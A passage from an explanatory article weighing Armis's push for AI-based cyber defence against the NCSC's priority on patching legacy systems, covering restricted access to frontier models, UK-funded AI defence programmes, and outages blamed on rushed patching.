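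Armis and the NCSC agree on more than this suggests. The NCSC also wants AI defences, and Horne called AI potentially "one of the greatest opportunities in cyber defence". Armis also warns about old weaknesses. Its analysts recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter and dividing networks into zones to limit how far an intruder can move. In its survey, 21% of respondents had difficulty supporting legacy technology. Both want companies to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. They disagree mainly about what to do first, and the NCSC has the better case for most companies.

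One reason is that an AI tool cannot make up for a system that no longer receives fixes. It can identify and monitor an old server, but somebody still has to replace the server or cut it off from the network. The NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often used flaws that already had fixes, which suggests that patching would stop many of the attacks that worry Armis's respondents. Yet only 39% of those respondents said they were fixing vulnerabilities before an attack, fewer than the 49% who were deploying AI tools. The share who limited users' privileges, another basic precaution, fell from 42% to 37% in a year, although the list of options may have changed.

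A new tool can also introduce a weakness, because it needs access to much of the network to monitor it. The World Economic Forum reported in 2026 that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in 2025.

Armis's argument about speed is still sound, because a company that patches once a month gives AI-equipped attackers weeks to exploit a known flaw. The Zero Energy results also suggest that good maintenance alone won't stop attacks by the best AI models. The NCSC expected defenders to detect such attacks, but only if staff or software are monitoring for them. A company that has already replaced its old systems and patches promptly therefore has good reason to buy AI detection next.

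The makers of cheap technology share responsibility for it with the companies that buy it. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry knows how to build secure products but has too little commercial incentive to do so. Martin reported that the government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. That could move some of the cost from software buyers to software makers.

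### Access to the most capable models

Access to models, as well as money and skills, limited companies' AI defences in 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it chose through a programme called Project Glasswing, and a British company outside the programme could not use the model, whatever its budget. Such a company could still benefit when a participant fixed a flaw in a widely used product, because every customer who installed the update received the fix. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

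Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but the largest software makers, which already have the strongest security teams, are likely to gain most from it. A hospital trust with old equipment and two security staff would gain little from direct access because it would not have the people to check hundreds of reported flaws.

The government is trying to provide some of this capacity centrally. Martin describes a new £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat information, while security companies and open-source developers build agents to run inside organisations. This could help companies that lack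 expertise, if they are willing to let an outside agent act on their networks.

The NCSC thinks that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" as AI improves, because they control the systems under attack. They can install monitoring, change the network and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, though a company that does not know which machines it owns loses much of this advantage. The NCSC added that defenders would need investment and "disciplined adoption" to use the advantage.

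### The burden of patching

Companies still have to install the fixes for the flaws that AI finds. Horne said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month.

Makers bundle fixes together, and many fixes concern features that a given company does not use, so a thousand fixes create fewer than a thousand separate jobs for each company. But for every update, staff need to find out which machines it affects, test it on a few of them, schedule downtime, install it and be ready to undo it. Hospital equipment and factory controllers are especially awkward to update, because stopping them interrupts treatment or production.

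Rushing to patch software flaws can itself cause faults. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported on a series of outages at large organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA. The American government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that its own did not stem from AI. But organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

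A company therefore has to weigh the chance of an attack during a week of testing against the chance that an untested update will stop its business. It can reduce both risks by updating a small group of machines first, then the rest within a day or two if nothing breaks. AI can help by ranking the updates and running the tests, but the company also needs spare equipment to test on and staff who can reverse a bad update at night. Many of the organisations that told Armis they lacked resources for AI tools may also lack this equipment and staff.
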